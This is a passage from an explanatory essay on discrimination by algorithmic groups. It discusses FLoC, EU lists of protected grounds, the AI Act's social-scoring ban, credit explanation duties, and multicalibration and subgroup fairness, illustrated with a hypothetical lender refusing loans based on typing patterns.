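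Google would also have let through a meaningful cohort, such as people who rarely compare prices before they buy, because no sensitive topic was involved. An online shop could then have raised its prices for everyone in the cohort. Google treated a group as worth protecting only if it was linked to a topic already on a list.

FLoC also made individuals easier to identify. Cohorts changed weekly, so a tracker could record the sequence of cohorts a device had belonged to. Berke and Calacci's data had only about 100 cohorts each week, but that allows about a million different sequences over three weeks, far more than their 305,312 browsing samples. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence after three weeks, and more than 95 percent did after four. Google cancelled FLoC in early 2022 in favour of its Topics system. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced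 the retirement of Topics as well.

### Closed, open and hybrid lists

Discrimination law's lists of protected grounds differ in how much room they leave for new groups. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a list closed if it names every ground it covers. The EU directives on equal treatment have closed lists, so a company that rejects people with foreign-sounding surnames doesn't directly discriminate under them, though it may discriminate indirectly. At the other extreme, Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that everyone is equal before the law and names no grounds.

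Hybrid lists, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call semi-closed, fall between these. One example is Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, whose list ends with the open phrase "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights interprets those words in light of the grounds that the article names, so they don't cover every difference between people, but they can cover some unfamiliar ones. In *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010), the court considered a rule under which prisoners serving fixed terms of 15 years or more needed a minister's approval for early release, while those serving shorter terms or life did not. It accepted that the length of a sentence was an "other status" and found the rule discriminatory. Long-term prisoners are easy to describe as a group, but they don't share an ethnicity, a religion or anything else on the list.

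A closed list lets companies know in advance what they may not do, and a parliament has voted on its contents. It also keeps trivial disputes out of court, such as a complaint that owners of one type of car pay slightly more tax than owners of another. An open list lets judges respond to kinds of unfairness that legislators didn't foresee, and some cases that look trivial may turn out to belong to a larger pattern.

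Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of protected grounds for decisions made by algorithms. A customer could then challenge a decision based on her postcode or car directly, without proving that it harmed women or an ethnic minority. They would also not limit justifications to a fixed set, because algorithms have too many uses for legislators to list every acceptable exception. A company would have to justify the difference in treatment, as it already must in cases of indirect discrimination. Courts would ask for stronger reasons when a ground resembled those on the list, for instance because it reflected prejudice.

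It is unclear what this would do for Group 2 or the 800. If a new ground must resemble the listed ones before a court will consider it, typing rhythm probably fails because it has no history of exclusion or prejudice. Without that requirement, companies could have to defend almost any distinction they draw. The proposal is best read as always requiring a company to give reasons, with the resemblance affecting only how good they must be. The lender would then have to justify its refusals, but it might succeed by pointing out that the 800 default twice as often as everyone else.

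An applicant couldn't sue the lender in Strasbourg under the existing Article 14 either. The article covers only the enjoyment of rights in the Convention, which doesn't include a right to a loan. She would also have to bring her case against her government, for failing to protect her from the lender.

### Three ways into the law

Wachter considers it unrealistic to expect the EU's own court to add new grounds. In 2014 the court decided that obesity was not a separate ground under the employment directive, although it might sometimes count as a disability. It also refused to combine grounds in the case of David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin whose pension scheme would support a surviving partner only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before he turned 60. Parris couldn't meet this condition because Ireland didn't recognise same-sex partnerships until after he turned 60.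 The court held that combining age and sexual orientation did not create a new category of discrimination when the rule discriminated on neither ground alone.

Wachter therefore considers whether three principles underlying the law could extend protection to algorithmic groups. First, she asks whether these groups have the features that usually make a group worth protecting, such as a history of oppression or a shared social identity, and finds that they mostly don't. She then asks whether the people who use such groups commit the wrong that the law is meant to prevent. On her account, someone who discriminates treats one group as morally inferior to another, but a bank that sorts customers by mouse movements has no such belief about them. Finally, she considers the law's aim of closing gaps between groups, which doesn't help either because nobody may be able to show that people who move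 a mouse in a certain way are worse off than others.

Most theories of equality value people's ability to plan their lives. She argues that courts and legislators should therefore treat artificial immutability (people's lack of control over a criterion a model has learned) as a reason for protection.

She would require companies to justify important automated decisions before making them, under what she and Brent Mittelstadt call a right to reasonable inferences. A company would have to explain why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

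The lender could probably meet the requirement of accuracy, at least for this year's applicants. It would have more trouble explaining why a dim screen is an acceptable basis for refusing a loan. Since Wachter thinks a model can make almost anything relevant, her proposal depends mostly on the word "acceptable", which regulators would still have to define. Mann and Matzner also object that the right isn't specifically about treating some people worse than others. That is a weakness in a theory of discrimination, but it is an advantage here because a woman could use the right even if nobody else had been put in her group.

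### A ban on scores taken out of context

The EU's AI Act bans social scoring without relying on a list of protected groups. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, the ban applies only when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the result leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also be either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers companies as well as governments.

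The Commission's guidelines give the examples of a tax authority that selects people for inspection by their social habits and internet connections, and an agency that looks for fraud among students with housing grants using their internet connections and family circumstances. The people selected in these examples need not have anything in common with one another. The ban protects anyone whose score from one part of life is used in another, whatever group the score puts them in.

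Ordinary credit scoring is outside the ban if lenders use relevant financial data and don't treat people disproportionately. It is less clear whether the ban covers the lender's model. If the lender bought records of how people type to their friends, the data would come from an unrelated context. But if it records how they fill in its own application form, it could argue that the data comes from the context of the loan. It could add that it measures each applicant once, not over a period of time. An applicant could reply that dimming a screen isn't bad behaviour, so refusing a loan because of it is disproportionate. The guidelines don't settle this with certainty, since the European Commission describes them as non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's court.

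The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the powers to enforce it since 2 August of that year. When FPF wrote its analysis, no authority had announced any action under the ban. An older Dutch case shows that such protection can work. The tax administration kept a register of people it suspected of fraud, drawing on its own records and information from other bodies. The Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and its purpose wasn't clear enough. The authority didn't need to identify a protected group in the register to reach that conclusion.

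### Limits on data and duties to explain

Legislators can also restrict what information a company uses. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 for sector-specific rules over general rules for all algorithms, and the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is a good example. From 20 November 2026, national laws under the directive must require lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders may not use social networks as a source. Typing rhythm would be hard to fit into this description, so the rule would help the 800 without anyone having to discover that they are a group. The drawback is that someone with little financial history might have got a loan based on other information.

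Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people generally have a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computer, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. As Mann and Matzner noted in 2020, the article doesn't cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. The EU's court has since narrowed that gap by holding, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The court described the scoring as putting people into groups with comparable characteristics and predicting their behaviour from that of the group, which is also a fair description of the lender's model.

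In 2025 the court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It decided that she was entitled to meaningful information about the procedure and principles behind the assessment. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data about her would have changed the result might be. The lender might therefore have to tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if her screen had been brighter.

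American lenders have a similar duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The official commentary on the rule requires lenders to give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit, and uses "age of automobile" as an example. A refused member of Group 2 could therefore learn that her car had counted against her. She would then know what to complain about, but the duty to explain doesn't ensure that the reason is a good one.

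Laws on personalised prices mostly require even less. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required online traders to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to display a notice that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. A shop that charges users of one browser more could comply with either law without mentioning browsers. A customer who sees the notice can compare prices elsewhere, which protects her about as well as knowing her cohort would, perhaps better. But she can't tell from the notice whether she is paying more than other people, or why.

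### Accuracy for many groups at once

Computer scientists have a way to protect an enormous number of groups without naming each one. A model is calibrated if its predictions are right on average, so that 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent risk of default do default. But errors for different groups can cancel out, as when the model gives a 10 percent risk to two equally large groups whose default rates are 4 and 16 percent.

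In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. The analyst chooses a collection C of tests, each of which picks out a set of people S, such as everyone who applied at night. The predictions p(x) must then satisfy

|average of (y − p(x)) among people in S with p(x) = v| ≤ α

for every set S in C and every predicted value v. Here y is 1 for someone who defaults and 0 for someone who repays, and α is the largest error the analyst will tolerate. Very small sets are exempt, since a few people's results are mostly luck.

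The algorithm searches for people in one set who share a predicted value and whose average error is too large, changes their predictions to their true average, and searches again. Suppose a lender has 4,000 past borrowers, 1,000 in each row of the table below, and starts by predicting a risk of 10 percent for everyone. The lender's tests can pick out everyone, people who applied at night, people with dim screens, and people in both of those groups.

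| Borrowers | Actual default rate | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dim screen | 16% | 10% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Night, bright screen | 4% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Day, dim screen | 4% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Day, bright screen | 16% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 16% |

At the start, the prediction is right on average both for people who applied at night and for people with dim screens, because 16 and 4 percent average to 10. Only the test for both habits together reveals an error, which step 1 corrects. The 3,000 people still predicted to default at 10 percent actually default at 8 percent, so step 2 lowers their predictions to match. Night applicants with a prediction of 8 percent actually default at 4 percent, so step 3 lowers their predictions to 4, and step 4 does the same for people with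 dim screens. Everyone left at 8 percent has a true rate of 16 percent, and step 5 raises their predictions to match.

The process has to end because every correction reduces the average squared error, which can't start above 1 or fall below 0. Moving the predictions for a share w of the people by d reduces the error by w × d². Step 1, for example, moved the predictions for a quarter of the borrowers by 0.06, which reduced the error by 0.0009. If the algorithm corrects only gaps larger than α in sets with at least a share γ of the people, it therefore stops after at most 1/(γα²) corrections.

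### Which tests should count?

Without the test for both habits, the algorithm would have stopped immediately and left everyone at 10 percent. The guarantee covers only the sets that the analyst's tests can pick out, and the analyst can't test for every possible set. One possible set contains exactly the people who will default. To be accurate for that set, the model would have to give each member a risk of nearly 100 percent, which requires knowing the future.

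Researchers usually settle for sets that a fairly simple program can pick out from the recorded data. These cover far more groups than a list of six or seven grounds, since a few dozen features can be combined in thousands of ways. But which groups such a program can find depends on what the lender recorded. Suppose again that 100 workers at the failing delivery company account for all the extra defaults among the 800. If the lender records employers, a test can find these workers, and the algorithm will lower the predicted risk of the other 700 from 12 to 6 percent, so they would get their loans. If it doesn't, all 800 may stay at 12 percent, and the model can still be multicalibrated.

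In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a rich collection of groups for unfairness can be as hard as the hardest general problems of learning from data, though approximate methods often work well. If the lender ran thousands of tests, it would also need new data to rule out gaps due to chance.

Multicalibration removes the need to name groups, but someone still has to decide which features to record and which combinations to test. Those decisions resemble the choice of variables in clustering, and they raise Goodman's problem again. An analyst could easily program a test for a group made up of people who apply after midnight before 2030 and people who apply at midday from 2030 on, and needs some reason to leave that test out.

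### Accurate predictions and refused loans

Even perfect accuracy for the 800 might make them worse off. Suppose the lender first gives all 10,000 applicants a risk of 6.5 percent and lends to anyone below 10 percent, so the 800 get their loans. Then an analyst adds a test that picks out the typing pattern. The algorithm raises the 800's predicted risk to 12 percent, their actual default rate, and the lender refuses them all. The 704 who would have repaid lose their loans because the model became more accurate about their group.

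Multicalibration is still worth having because it prevents a lender from overstating the risk of any group that its tests can find, such as the 700 who didn't work for the delivery company. But it only constrains predictions, and using an accurate prediction can still be unfair, as when a life insurer charges Amy, the abuse victim, more.

Kearns and colleagues apply a similar idea to decisions. One version of their subgroup fairness concerns people who would have repaid. It compares the share of them that the lender refuses in each group with the share it refuses overall, and multiplies the difference by the size of the group. If the lender refuses the 800, it turns away 704 of the 9,352 applicants who would have repaid, or 7.5 percent. Within the 800, it turns away all of them. The 704 make up 7.04 percent of all applicants, so the result is

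0.0704 × (1 − 0.075) ≈ 0.065.

If the limit were 0.05, the lender's rule would fail this test of equal treatment, even though the predictions behind it can pass a test of accuracy for the 800. Small groups get much less protection. The lender refuses all 20 nurses who fit the typing pattern, 19 of whom would have repaid, yet the result for them is only about 0.002.

The 800 fail this test because they are exactly the people the lender refuses. Any other rule that turned away 704 good borrowers would fail too if the tests could pick out the people it refused. An analyst could avoid this by leaving the lender's rule out of the tests, but would then have to explain why night workers or nurses should be protected from unequal refusals when people who fit the typing pattern are not.
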